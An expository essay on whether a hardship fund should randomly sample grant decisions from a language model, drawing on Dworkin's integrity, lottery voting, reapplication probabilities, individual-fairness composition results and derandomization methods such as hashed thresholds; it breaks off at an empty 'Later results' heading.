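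### Integrity

Dworkin's explanation is that people expect a further virtue from the state, which he calls integrity: the state should act on one coherent set of principles, as we expect an honest person to do. To justify the ban for half of women, Parliament would have to rely on a principle that it must reject to justify the permission for the other half. The fault is in the law itself, even if each member who voted for it acted reasonably.

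The hardship fund is in the same position when it pays Anna and refuses Ben, who has the same arrears. Paying Anna implies that arrears like hers amount to serious hardship, and refusing Ben implies that they don't.

Dworkin accepts that parties may bargain over which principles the law will follow, as long as the law then applies those principles to everyone. He objects to a compromise within the principles, where the law follows one side's view for some people and the other side's for the rest.

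Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, quotes the two demands that Dworkin derives from this idea. Lawmakers should try to make the whole body of law morally coherent, and those who apply the law should treat it as coherent as far as possible. Marmor considers only whether the demand on lawmakers has value. The second demand is the one that fits the fund's assessors, because they apply a policy that somebody else wrote. Even a good defence of untidy bargains between lawmakers would not show that an official may apply the resulting rule to one tenant and not to the next.

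Dworkin's demand for integrity applies to matters of principle and leaves governments much freer on matters of policy. If tenants who meet the rules have a right to a grant, the fund must treat them consistently, but if the fund is only spreading money around the town to reduce evictions, it has more of the freedom that a city has over parking.

### Replies to Dworkin

One reply is to defend compromise, as the law professor Annette Clark does on abortion. She proposes looking for intermediate positions because many people believe both that women have a strong interest in deciding for themselves and that human life has intrinsic value. But an intermediate law can divide cases by something that matters to both sides, such as the stage of pregnancy. A single set of principles could justify such a law, so it would not be a checkerboard. The fund's equivalent would be a partial grant. Sampling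 is not intermediate in this sense, because each applicant gets everything or nothing.

Robert Westmoreland rejects Dworkin's claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. If he is right, people who find the idea of integrity obscure can still have good reasons to oppose these laws.

Disagreement about justice raises a harder problem. Waldron's *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (2019) describes integrity as the law keeping to its existing commitments even when they are arguably wrong or unjust. In the 1990s, he had argued that a society divided about justice has no uncontroversial account of justice to set against integrity. The fund has the same difficulty. Integrity requires it to apply one view of hardship but doesn't determine whose, and assessors whose view isn't chosen can ask why consistency should matter more than getting the answer right.

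Critics can also point out that societies tolerate a good deal of variation. American states have long had different abortion laws, so a woman's rights can depend on which state she lives in. *Rescuing Roe* (Simson and Simson, 2022) describes a growing number of laws at least as restrictive as the Mississippi law at issue in *Dobbs*, the case in which the Supreme Court later ended the constitutional right to abortion. Dworkin answers that integrity applies within a political community, and that the American constitution treats the states as separate communities with authority over many questions of principle.

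That answer doesn't cover judges in the same system, such as the American federal judges whose sentences for the same crime differed by years. But each judge was trying to find the right sentence, and nobody had arranged for harsh judges to get their share of offenders. People may put up with such variation because it is hard to remove, and many want to reduce it. A fund that samples its decisions from one model would be producing the variation on purpose. (Variation between separate institutions that hold different values is easier to defend.)

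### Letting one ballot decide

Lottery voting shares influence among voters while keeping the same law for everyone. Each person votes, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the matter. An option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning.

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed this method for electing legislators. He was concerned about minorities who lose every election, since a group with 10% of the vote in each district may never win a seat. Under lottery voting, luck would largely average out across districts. In a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 5% support everywhere would have at least a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats, and less than a 0.6% chance of winning none.

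Amar opposed using the method for other decisions. A state has only one governor, so there is nothing to average, and an eccentric who won by luck could paralyse the government. He also opposed using it for votes on individual bills, because the losers could resubmit their proposal the next day and get the opposite result. He wanted minorities to have a proportional share of the seats in a legislature that passed laws by majority vote, with each law applying to everyone.

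Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends lottery voting to decisions themselves. In his example, three-quarters of the people care only about saving money, and the other quarter care about beauty and the environment. They must make four decisions, on matters such as street cleaning and planting trees. Under majority rule, the majority gets its way on all four. Tossing a coin each time would give the minority two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting would give them one on average.

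This is an argument for proportional influence as a political principle. Giving every voter the same chance of casting the deciding ballot treats people as equals, and it means larger groups win more often and smaller groups win sometimes. It doesn't guarantee a proportional result, since the aesthetes would have a 32% chance of losing all four decisions. Saunders accepts this because they would still have a real chance of winning the next vote.

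Deciding in proportion to opinion means people get their way less often overall. In another of Saunders's examples, five people disagree with three others on eight decisions. Majority rule satisfies each of the five eight times, for a total of 40. If each group won in proportion to its size, the five would each get their way five times and the three would each get theirs three times, for a total of 34. Sampling grant decisions lowers average agreement in the same way. Saunders thinks a lower total can be worth accepting when the alternative is to exclude the same people every time.

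He doesn't recommend lottery voting in general. If different people are in the minority on each question, he thinks majority rule may well be better. Lottery voting suits conflicts of interest between lasting groups when neither option is terrible, and he suspects it works best when the stakes are fairly low and people trust one another. His example is friends choosing a restaurant, which is a much less serious matter than an eviction.

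He also excludes purely factual disputes, where a majority can be far better evidence than one ballot. Suppose there is a right answer about whether a tenant qualifies, and each of 101 assessors independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A ballot drawn at random is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right about 98% of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. Saunders doubts that the theorem's assumptions often hold in politics, and assessors who trained together may well make the same mistakes. But where the fund's rules do give a right answer, drawing a single ballot ignores much of what the assessors know between them.

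### What the theorem on random dictatorship proves

Lottery voting also has a mathematical argument in its favour. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which procedures are strategy-proof, meaning that they never reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. Drawing one ballot at random is strategy-proof because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter wants it to name their real favourite.

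One consequence of his theorem, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, applies under four conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- Every voter ranks all of them, without ties.
- An option has no chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it.
- No voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking.

Any procedure that meets these conditions must be a random dictatorship, which picks one voter by chance and adopts that voter's first choice. Some voters may have a higher chance of being picked than others, but in lottery voting all voters have the same chance.

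The result gives little support to sampling grant decisions. The fund's assessors have only two options, and with two options a simple majority vote is also strategy-proof. Assessors who knew that a model would copy their answers would have no reason to lie under either system. The result also assumes that voters are never indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that without this assumption, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

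If the fund added a third option, such as a partial grant, random dictatorship could produce a lottery that every assessor likes less than that option. For example, 60% of assessors might value a full grant at 1, a partial grant at 0.7 and a refusal at 0, while the other 40% value a refusal at 1, a partial grant at 0.7 and a full grant at 0. Drawing a ballot is then worth 0.6 on average to the first group and 0.4 to the second, while a certain partial grant is worth 0.7 to everyone. But the partial grant can never win, because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard listed drawing a ballot among his "unattractive examples". He took the theorem as evidence of how much a community must give up to make its voting strategy-proof.

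### A model as a thousand ballots

A model with a calibrated spread is equivalent to lottery voting with a new draw for each application. Suppose 100 assessors vote by ballot on a standard application, and 60 vote to accept it. If a clerk draws one of these ballots at random, the chance of an acceptance is 60/100, the same as the model's acceptance rate. If the clerk puts the ballot back and draws again for each of the 1,000 applicants, the results have the same probabilities as 1,000 separate runs of the model.

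Saunders's procedure would use only one draw. The ballot drawn would settle whether applicants in these circumstances qualify, and the fund would then pay all 1,000 or none. Drawing again for each person would turn lottery voting into a checkerboard that separates applicants by random number instead of year of birth.

Separate draws create a further problem when the applications differ. Suppose some applicants have large debts and no children, and others have three children and small debts. The 60% of assessors who think debt matters most would pay the first kind and refuse the second, and the other 40% would do the opposite. If the fund draws one assessor's ballot and applies it to both kinds, its policy always matches some assessor's view. If it draws separately for one applicant of each kind, it pays both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and refuses both with the same probability. So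 48% of the time, its two decisions together match no assessor's view.

### One draw for everyone or a new draw for each person

Most of Dworkin's case against checkerboards fails against a single draw that binds everyone, but much of it holds against separate draws:

| Objection | One draw for all applicants | A new draw for each applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applicants get different decisions | Does not apply | Applies |
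| The fund relies on a principle for one applicant that it rejects for another | Does not apply to identical cases | Applies |
| An irrelevant fact, such as year of birth, fixes who loses | Does not apply | Does not apply |

If the fund draws once, it adopts one view of hardship and applies it to everybody. That seems to fit the kind of compromise Dworkin allows, in which people compromise over which principles to follow. It also gives the fund a policy. Latham-Gambi's *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* examines the idea that politics arises from a felt need for a common decision when people disagree. A single draw meets that need, but 1,000 separate draws leave the fund without a common answer to whether people in these circumstances qualify.

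Integrity can still be an objection to single draws on different subjects, since one faction may win the vote on rent arrears and another the vote on heating bills. Saunders points out that majority rule can be inconsistent too, because different majorities may favour lower taxes, more spending on schools and more spending on defence when the budget allows only two of the three. He would put questions that depend on each other into a single vote, and he accepts that sharing power will still mean some loss of coherence. His answer doesn't help with 1,000 identical applications, because a majority vote on what such applicants should get would treat them all alike.

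Separate draws improve on Dworkin's example in one respect. Every applicant to the fund has a 60% chance, while a woman born in an even year has no chance under his imaginary law. But suppose Parliament held a lottery for each woman who wanted an abortion. The women would have equal chances, but Parliament would still be treating abortion as a crime for one woman and a right for another in the same circumstances. People who object to the birth-year law would probably object to the lottery too.

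A defender of sampling might reply that the fund does follow a single principle, which is to give each view influence in proportion to its support. That principle could justify holding the draw, but it gives the fund no reason to think that Anna is in serious hardship and Ben isn't. Parliament could defend its checkerboard the same way, so anyone who accepts the reply for grants should also accept it for abortion.

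The principle also suits voters better than assessors. Saunders's voters govern themselves and are bound by the result. The fund's assessors decide whether other people can pay their rent, and their job is to apply the fund's policy. It is hard to see why making up 40% of the staff should entitle strict assessors to refuse 400 people. Taxpayers who fund the grants, or tenants who may need one, have a better claim to influence, but that claim is to help shape the policy.

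The fund could satisfy that claim by choosing a panel by lot and asking it to set one rule for everyone. Amar notes that juries work in a similar way, since courts can select jurors by lot but usually require a unanimous verdict. If 60% of the public favoured paying the standard application, a panel of 11 that voted by majority would favour it about 75% of the time, so the minority view would win less often than under lottery voting. But the panel would nearly always include some members of the minority, who could argue for a stricter test of arrears for every applicant.

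## What happens when people can apply again?

So far, we have assumed that each applicant to the hardship fund gets one draw. In practice, people often apply again after a refusal. If the model makes a fresh draw each time, a second application can succeed where the first failed, even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

### The chance of at least one acceptance

Suppose a model accepts an application with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. It rejects the application once with probability 1 − p, twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other sequence contains at least one acceptance. Someone who is willing to apply up to n times therefore gets the grant with probability

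1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Acceptance rate on one run | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% | nearly 100% |

If refused applicants can apply again, the final results no longer match the split among human assessors. Suppose everyone the fund refused tried once more. The fund would end up paying about 840 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 600. Each run would still match the assessors' 60% split, but only 16% of applicants would end up refused, even though 40% of assessors would refuse them. A third round would lower that share further.

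The standard people have to meet also depends on their persistence. Someone who applies once has an even chance of a grant if half the assessors would accept the application. Someone who applies five times has an even chance if 13% would accept it, and someone who applies ten times needs only 7%.

None of this happens with a model that always gives the same answer to the same application, because the formula returns 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1. Applicants can still try rewording their letters, since models sometimes respond differently to the same facts written in another style, as Priest found with consumer complaints.

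### Identical applicants, different numbers of attempts

The best defence of sampling, that it gives identical applicants the same chance, fails when people can apply again. Suppose Anna and Ben have identical applications that the model accepts 30% of the time. Anna applies only once, but Ben will apply up to five times, so her chance of a grant is 30% and his is 83%.

Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento analyse this problem in *Fairness Under Composition*, using college admissions as their main example. They argue that students care most about getting into at least one college, so they apply the individual fairness test to the chance of at least one acceptance. They call this OR fairness. If two equally good students apply to different numbers of colleges, the admissions system will generally fail the test, even if every college treats them identically. Dwork and Ilvento point out that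 students can apply to more colleges if they can afford the fees, have more time or get better advice.

The same advantages would help applicants to the fund. Ben may have a friend who works in a benefits office and knows that the model draws its answers at random. Anna may reasonably assume that a refusal means she doesn't qualify.

### Fair one at a time, unfair together

Giving everyone the same number of attempts solves the problem for identical applicants, but not for applicants who are only similar. Dwork and Ilvento prove that some classifiers that are individually fair on their own are not when combined, even if everyone faces all of them. This holds unless the metric treats every pair of people as either identical or completely different.

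Two attempts are enough to see why. If one applicant has a chance p on each run and the other has a higher chance q, the gap between their chances of at least one acceptance is

[1 − (1 − q)²] − [1 − (1 − p)²] = (q − p)(2 − p − q)

The original gap was q − p. The second factor is greater than 1 whenever p + q is less than 1, so in those cases a second attempt widens the gap. Suppose two applicants have chances of 10% and 15%, and the metric puts them 0.05 apart, so that a single run just satisfies individual fairness:

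| Attempts | Applicant with 10% per run | Applicant with 15% per run | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 2 | 19% | 28% | 9 |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 15 |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 8 |
| 30 | 96% | 99% | 3 |

The gap eventually closes because both applicants become almost certain to succeed, but it stays above the permitted 5 points until the 26th attempt, and few people apply that many times.

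Reapplication is safer when acceptance rates are higher. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the gap stays within the limit if everyone has at least a 50% chance from the existing decisions and at least a 50% chance from the new one. Suppose the fund's model accepts one name at a rate of 0.63 and another at 0.56. After two attempts, their chances of being accepted at least once are 86.3% and 80.6%, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.7. Reapplication therefore magnifies small differences most when acceptance is rare, as it is for a competitive job.

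### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often a second committee of human reviewers would reach a different decision. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and accepted any that either committee chose. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

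| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, about one in seven rejected papers (14.9%) would have been accepted if resubmitted unchanged to a second committee. If decisions were pure chance, the second committee would have accepted 22.7% of them, the average acceptance rate for all papers. The actual figure was lower because papers differ in quality, and a rejection is evidence that a paper is weak.

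The formula is exact for one application with a known acceptance rate, but it overstates the effect of second attempts for a mixed group of applications, where many of those rejected never had much chance. With the average rate of 22.7%, the formula predicts that at least one of two committees would accept 40% of papers, but the real share was 34%.

Luck mattered more for the most selective decisions. One committee recommended 29 papers for the conference's featured talks and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

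Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that authors should not let a rejection discourage them too much. This is sound advice, and experienced researchers seem to follow it. Cortes and Lawrence found where 680 of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared. But a newcomer who doesn't know how noisy the process is may give up. Authors' beliefs about their odds also seem to have affected whether they persisted in 2021. After seeing the first reviews, authors outside the experiment withdrew their papers at a 45% higher rate than authors inside it, probably because those inside knew they had two chances.

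These results also support letting people try again, because a second attempt gets some good papers accepted after an unlucky first review. But it doesn't correct lucky acceptances, since nobody whose paper gets in asks for another review. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones on each run. After five attempts, it will have accepted almost all of the qualified applicants and 67% of the unqualified ones.

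### Applicants who adapt to the system

Applicants can also change what they submit. Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who respond in this way. Braverman and Garg (2020) show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that random decisions can discourage people from gaming the system.

In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified. An unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one, but the effort required is equal to half the value of being accepted. Under a fixed rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified, every unqualified applicant makes that effort, so the rule decides correctly for only half the applicants. A random rule does better by always accepting applicants who look qualified and accepting the rest half the time. Passing for qualified then raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by only 50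 percentage points, which isn't worth the effort, so nobody does it and the rule decides correctly for 75% of applicants.

That advantage depends on each person applying once. If unqualified people can apply five times undisguised, 97% of them get in, and the rule is right about only 52% of people. Repeated attempts can also restore the incentive to cheat. An embellishment that raises someone's chance on each attempt from 10% to 15% adds 5 percentage points to their overall chance if they apply once, but 15 if they use the same embellished form ten times. Braverman and Garg raise a similar difficulty about separate institutions, which would have to coordinate their randomness because a person's final chances depend on how many institutions are deciding.

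They suggest using noisier information instead, such as a test score that partly depends on how well someone slept. In some of their examples, a fixed rule applied to noisy scores is more accurate than one applied to exact scores, and it gives more equal treatment to groups that differ in how easily they can game the scores. But noisy scores have the same weakness as a random draw. They observe that heavy reliance on the SAT, an American college admissions test, favours students who can afford to take it several times.

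Language models have made it easy to improve an application. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studies job applicants who use them to rewrite their CVs. In the paper's mathematical model, rewriting replaces a CV's style but keeps its facts, and applicants submit the original or the rewrite, whichever scores higher. People with access to a stronger language model therefore do better than equally qualified people without it.

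Their remedy is for the employer to rewrite every CV with its own model and use the higher of the two scores, which gives each applicant a second "ticket". They tested this on 520 CVs from designers and project managers, using an open-source program to score them. A random half of the applicants had GPT-4o. For a project manager job, the results were:

| What the other half had | Gap without second ticket | Gap with second ticket |
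|---|---|---|
| No language model | 10 points | 5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 points | 3 points |

The gap is the difference between the two halves' acceptance rates for qualified applicants. Applying again clearly helped people who had no language model but made little difference to people who had a weaker one. The overall acceptance rate for qualified applicants stayed low, rising from 11% to 14% in the first comparison.

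Cohen and colleagues also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as the employer adds more tickets, provided its model is at least as good as the best one available to applicants. But they assume a pass mark so high that no unqualified applicant ever reaches it, so extra tickets can't let in the wrong people. A model that matches human disagreement, however, gives almost everyone some chance. If the fund ran such a model three times for everybody and paid anyone who got at least one acceptance, its applicants would again have equal chances, but at 94% instead of 60%. The fund could bring them back to 60% by cutting the acceptance rate on each run to 26%, which would have the same effect as one draw at 60%.

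### Officials who run the model again

An official can exploit repeated draws too. If the official wants to refuse an application with acceptance rate p, the chance of getting at least one refusal in n runs is 1 − pⁿ. At a 60% acceptance rate, that is 40% with one run, 78% with three and 92% with five. Five runs also have a 91% chance of producing both answers, which lets the official choose the outcome and file it as the model's decision.

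This can happen in good faith, since an official might run a case again to check a refusal that looks wrong. If the official reruns refusals once for applicants who seem sympathetic, those applicants have an 84% chance of a grant, while everyone else has 60%. Names and writing style could easily influence who seems sympathetic to the official, even if the model ignores them.

Institutions face a similar temptation. Braverman and Garg prove that if a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, an institution that promised to use it can become even more accurate by breaking that promise. Once the random rule has persuaded people not to disguise themselves, a sharp cutoff would identify the qualified ones more accurately. People would then start disguising themselves again in the next round, so the benefit of randomness lasts only if someone can make the institution keep its promise.

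There is little evidence on how often officials or recruiters rerun a model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites anecdotal reports that some recruiters screen CVs with general-purpose language models without their employer's approval. An employer unaware that a recruiter is using a model would also be unaware of any reruns. The nine models tested in the paper did not reliably decline to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates. If the choice varies from run to run, a recruiter with a favourite could keep rerunning the model until it picks that person.

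### Which rules help, and whom they burden

Limiting everyone to one application restores equal chances. But with a limit of three, people who stop after one refusal still have a 60% chance, while people who use all three attempts have 94%. The one-application limit hurts anyone who makes mistakes on the form or forgets a document, and these are often people with nobody to help them. The fund would also have to stop households from applying under several names.

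The fund could refuse to reconsider a case unless something relevant has changed, such as the loss of a job. This would stop people from resubmitting the same facts in better prose. But it would be hard on applicants who were refused only by chance. Their applications were as good as the successful ones, so they have nothing to add, and they may have to fall further into debt before they can try again.

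If the fund asks for changes, it should say which changes would be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in simulations where applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Rejected applicants who raise their scores to the last pass mark can still fail, because others have improved too and the mark has risen. Ceccon and colleagues therefore train a system to give advice meant to stay valid for a set period. A fund that samples its decisions couldn't promise success to people who follow its advice unless it stopped sampling in their cases.

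A fee discourages repeated applications, but it selects people partly by how much money they have. Suppose a grant is worth £500, each application costs £20 and 30% of applications are accepted. Applicants need 3.3 attempts on average, which cost £67, so anyone who can raise that much can expect to gain by reapplying until they succeed. The fee would have to exceed £150 before applying lost money on average, and few people in hardship could pay that even once.

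The fund also can't assume that people who keep paying think the system is fair. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,497 people. Participants could apply for a simulated loan up to ten times, paying 50 coins per application and gaining 100 for each approval. In one version, the model approved one group 20 percentage points less often than the other at every credit score. Members of that group rated the model as less fair, but the bias didn't affect people's willingness to keep applying. The stakes were small, so real debtors might react differently.

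If a right of appeal only gives people another run of the model, it is a second attempt, and those who use it have an 84% chance of success overall. A proper appeal examines reasons. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and jointly set conditions that the authors had to meet.

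An appeal of that kind would undermine the fund's sampling altogether. Suppose a panel hears Ben's appeal and decides that his arrears amount to serious hardship. The roughly 400 other applicants refused on the same facts then have an equally good case, and if they all appeal, the fund will have to pay everyone. If only some appeal, those who didn't know they could or were too worn down to try will lose out.

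**Logging every run** puts most of the burden on the fund instead of its applicants. The software would have to record each run automatically, including those an official discards, and the fund would need a rule that the first valid run counts. Auditors could then look for officials who rerun refusals for some applicants and not for others. The log would hold sensitive details about people in debt, so the fund would have to restrict access to it. It also wouldn't include anything an official did in a private chatbot account. Applicants could still try again, but the log would help the fund recognize a case it has already decided and return the earlier answer instead of generating a new one.

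## Can the random draw be made once and kept?

If the hardship fund stores its answer to a case and returns it whenever the same case comes back, nobody gains by applying twice. Derandomization generalizes this idea by replacing a decision-maker that makes a new random draw each time with a fixed rule that behaves similarly overall. The fund would use chance only once, to choose the rule.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that catches 99% of spam. If the filter makes a new random draw for every message, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect a few to get through. Random classifiers are also hard to test and debug. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) studies what happens to individual fairness when the randomness is removed.

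The model accepts case x with probability f(x). Every method below gives each case a threshold between 0 and 1 and accepts the case if f(x) is at least that threshold. The methods differ in which cases share a threshold.

The simplest method sets everyone's threshold at ½, which needs no draw. The fund would pay whenever most assessors would, so all 1,000 applicants would get a grant. Cotter and colleagues call this the standard approach and show that it can badly distort the totals. If f(x) is 0.51 for everybody, the original model rejects 49% of cases and the fixed rule rejects none.

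They also tested it on models that predict which law students will pass the bar exam. They added up the shares of successful students that a model identified at four settings. On new data, a threshold of ½ changed this total by 0.099, while a method based on hashing, explained below, changed it by 0.001.

### One threshold for everybody

The first random method draws a single number r, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and uses it for every case:

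accept x if f(x) ≥ r

When f(x) is 0.6, the applicant gets a grant if r is 0.6 or less, which has a 60% chance of happening. So before r is drawn, each applicant's chance of a grant is the same as it would be with fresh draws.

Wu and colleagues write individual fairness with two constants:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α · d(x, x′) + β

Here d is the distance between the two people, α limits how fast their chances may diverge as that distance grows, and β is an extra difference allowed however similar they are. Dwork and colleagues' condition has α = 1 and β = 0. For a fixed rule chosen at random, the left-hand side becomes the probability that the two people get different decisions.

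Two applicants who share a draw get different decisions with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|, the gap between their acceptance rates, so any α and β that the original model satisfied still hold.

The shared threshold also never refuses one applicant while paying another whom fewer assessors would accept. If 90% of assessors would accept one applicant and 60% would accept another, separate draws refuse the first and pay the second 6% of the time.

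The drawback is that the share of applicants who get a grant can be far from the target. On the fund's pile, the rule pays all 1,000 applicants with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays none. The share can also be far off when applications vary. If acceptance rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model would accept half the applicants on average. But it would accept 80% of them with a threshold of 0.2 and 10% with a threshold of 0.9, and both thresholds are as likely as one near 0.5.

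### A separate threshold for each application

Cotter and colleagues keep the share close to its target by giving each case its own threshold. They use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. If the function h produces whole numbers from 1 to k, a slightly simplified version of their rule is:

accept x if f(x) ≥ h(x)/k

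Suppose k is 1,000. If Anna's application hashes to 412, her threshold is 0.412, and with an acceptance rate of 0.6 she gets a grant. If Ben's hashes to 783, his threshold is 0.783 and he doesn't. Each would get the same answer tomorrow, because their applications would hash to the same numbers.

The fund picks h at random from a pairwise independent family of functions, which means that for any two different inputs, every pair of outputs has probability 1/k². Knowing Anna's threshold therefore gives no information about Ben's. The variance of a total depends only on the distributions of its individual terms and pairs of terms, so the number of grants has the same variance as it would with 1,000 separate draws. The fund would pay about 600 applicants, give or take 15.

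The rule also splits pairs as often as separate draws do, so on average 48% of pairs would get different decisions. Wu and colleagues prove that this can happen however similar people are. They construct a set of very similar cases whose acceptance rates are just above or below ½. The original model treats these cases fairly, but the hashed rule gives any two of them different decisions nearly half the time. They call the method almost maximally unfair because tossing a coin for each person would do the same.

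These figures assume that the 1,000 applications hash to different numbers, which they do only if the hash includes something that differs between them. If the fund hashes only income, rent arrears and number of children, every application has the same threshold, and the fund pays everyone or no one. To match the human share and pay about 600, the fund must also hash the name, the wording or an application number, which makes the decision depend on details that its own policy treats as irrelevant.

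Cotter and colleagues prove that no fixed rule avoids this. If a fraction m of the cases have identical inputs, and the model accepts them at rate p, then on some measure of performance every fixed rule differs from the model by at least m times the smaller of p and 1 − p. For the fund's pile, with only the relevant facts as inputs, the minimum difference is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If such applications were 1% of a varied caseload, the minimum would be 0.004, too small for the fund to notice in its totals, but the applicants in that 1% would still all get the same answer.

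### Similar applicants with the same threshold

Wu and colleagues combine the two methods by sorting applicants into groups and giving each group its own threshold. They do the sorting with a locality-sensitive hash, a randomly chosen function that separates two people with a probability equal to the distance between them:

Pr[g(x) ≠ g(x′)] = d(x, x′)

For example, applicants might owe between £0 and £1,000 in rent arrears, with the distance between two applicants measured as the difference in pounds divided by 1,000. A cut-off drawn at random from that range puts everyone below it in one group and everyone else in another. Two applicants who owe £450 and £500 land in different groups only if the cut-off falls between those amounts, which has a probability of 0.05, the same as their distance. Two applicants who owe the same amount are always in the same group.

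A second, ordinary hash then turns the group into a threshold:

accept x if f(x) ≥ h(g(x))/k

If two applicants are in the same group, they get different decisions only when their shared threshold falls between their acceptance rates. If they are in different groups, their thresholds are unrelated. Putting the two possibilities together, and writing f(x) for the lower of the two rates, the probability of different decisions is

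f(x′) − f(x) + 2f(x)(1 − f(x′)) · d(x, x′)

with an error of at most 2/k. The second term is the price of using more than one threshold. Take two applicants at distance 0.05 with acceptance rates of 0.60 and 0.62:

| Method | Chance that the two get different decisions |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 2% |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 4.3% |
| Separate hash for each application | 47.6% |

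Because f(x)(1 − f(x′)) is at most ¼, the second term is at most half the distance. A model that satisfied the fairness condition with constants α and β therefore satisfies it afterwards with α + ½ and β + 2/k.

This guarantee is an average over the possible draws, but the fund will use only one. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimate how many close pairs will get the same decision under a single draw. In their example, the original model meets Dwork and colleagues' condition, k is 500, and a pair is close if its distance is 0.05 or less. They conclude that, with probability at least ¾, the chosen rule gives the same decision to at least 76% of close pairs.

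The proof doesn't quite support the probability of ¾. That would require the variance of the share of split pairs to be no greater than the square of its mean, but the proof shows only that the variance is no greater than the mean. The simpler Markov's inequality gives the same 76% with probability at least ⅔. Either way, 76% is a cautious minimum, since the average across draws is at least 92%.

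The method is limited because only some measures of distance have a locality-sensitive hash, and somebody still has to choose the measure. But the hash needn't use all the information the model uses. The fund could give the model the whole letter and hash only income, arrears and children, so that an applicant's name could affect f(x) but not the threshold.

### How many groups to form

If the locality-sensitive hash reads only the facts about need, all 1,000 applicants are at distance 0. They form one group, and the result is the same as with a single shared threshold. If it also reads names and wording, the applicants divide into several groups. For groups of equal size, the results are:

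| Number of groups | Typical distance from 600 grants | Average share of pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 0% |
| 2 | 346 | 24% |
| 10 | 155 | 43% |
| 100 | 49 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 48% |

The first row is the shared threshold, and the last is the separate hash for each application. The rows between them are poor compromises, because ten groups split nearly as many pairs as 1,000 groups do but make the number of grants ten times as uncertain.

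Grouping works much better when the cases differ. Suppose the 1,000 applications fall into 50 kinds, with 20 identical applicants in each, and assessors divide 60/40 on every kind. If the hash gives each kind its own threshold, identical applicants always get the same decision, and the fund pays about 600 people, give or take 69. The total is close to the human share because some kinds succeed and others fail. But the rule doesn't reproduce the 60/40 division on any one kind, so it doesn't have a calibrated spread.

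Unless all groups share one threshold, the fund may also pay a person who owes less and refuse one who owes more. This could happen if £450 and £500 of arrears fall into groups with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8.

### Why a finite set of fixed rules is never perfectly fair

A computer stores r with a limited number of digits, so in practice the fund chooses from a finite list of rules. Wu and colleagues prove that no such list can satisfy the fairness condition with β = 0 if cases vary continuously and at least one rule on the list treats some people differently from others.

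Suppose the list has N rules, each equally likely to be picked. If a rule accepts some cases and refuses others, there are two people, as similar as we like, for whom it gives different decisions. The fund picks that rule with probability 1/N, so the two people have at least a 1/N chance of getting different decisions. Since α · d(x, x′) can be as close to 0 as we like, β must be at least 1/N.

The unavoidable β hardly matters for the fund. It is about 0.001 when the threshold is stored to three decimal places, and more digits make it smaller. It can be zero if cases come in steps. For example, arrears might rise in steps of £10, with the acceptance rate rising by one percentage point at each step. A threshold drawn from the 100 values 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1 then separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.01, which is exactly what the metric allows.

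The theorem makes clear that only the draw is fair, not the rule it produces. Once the fund has drawn a threshold of 0.6, the rule refuses every application with a rate of 0.599 and accepts every one with a rate of 0.601.

### Later results

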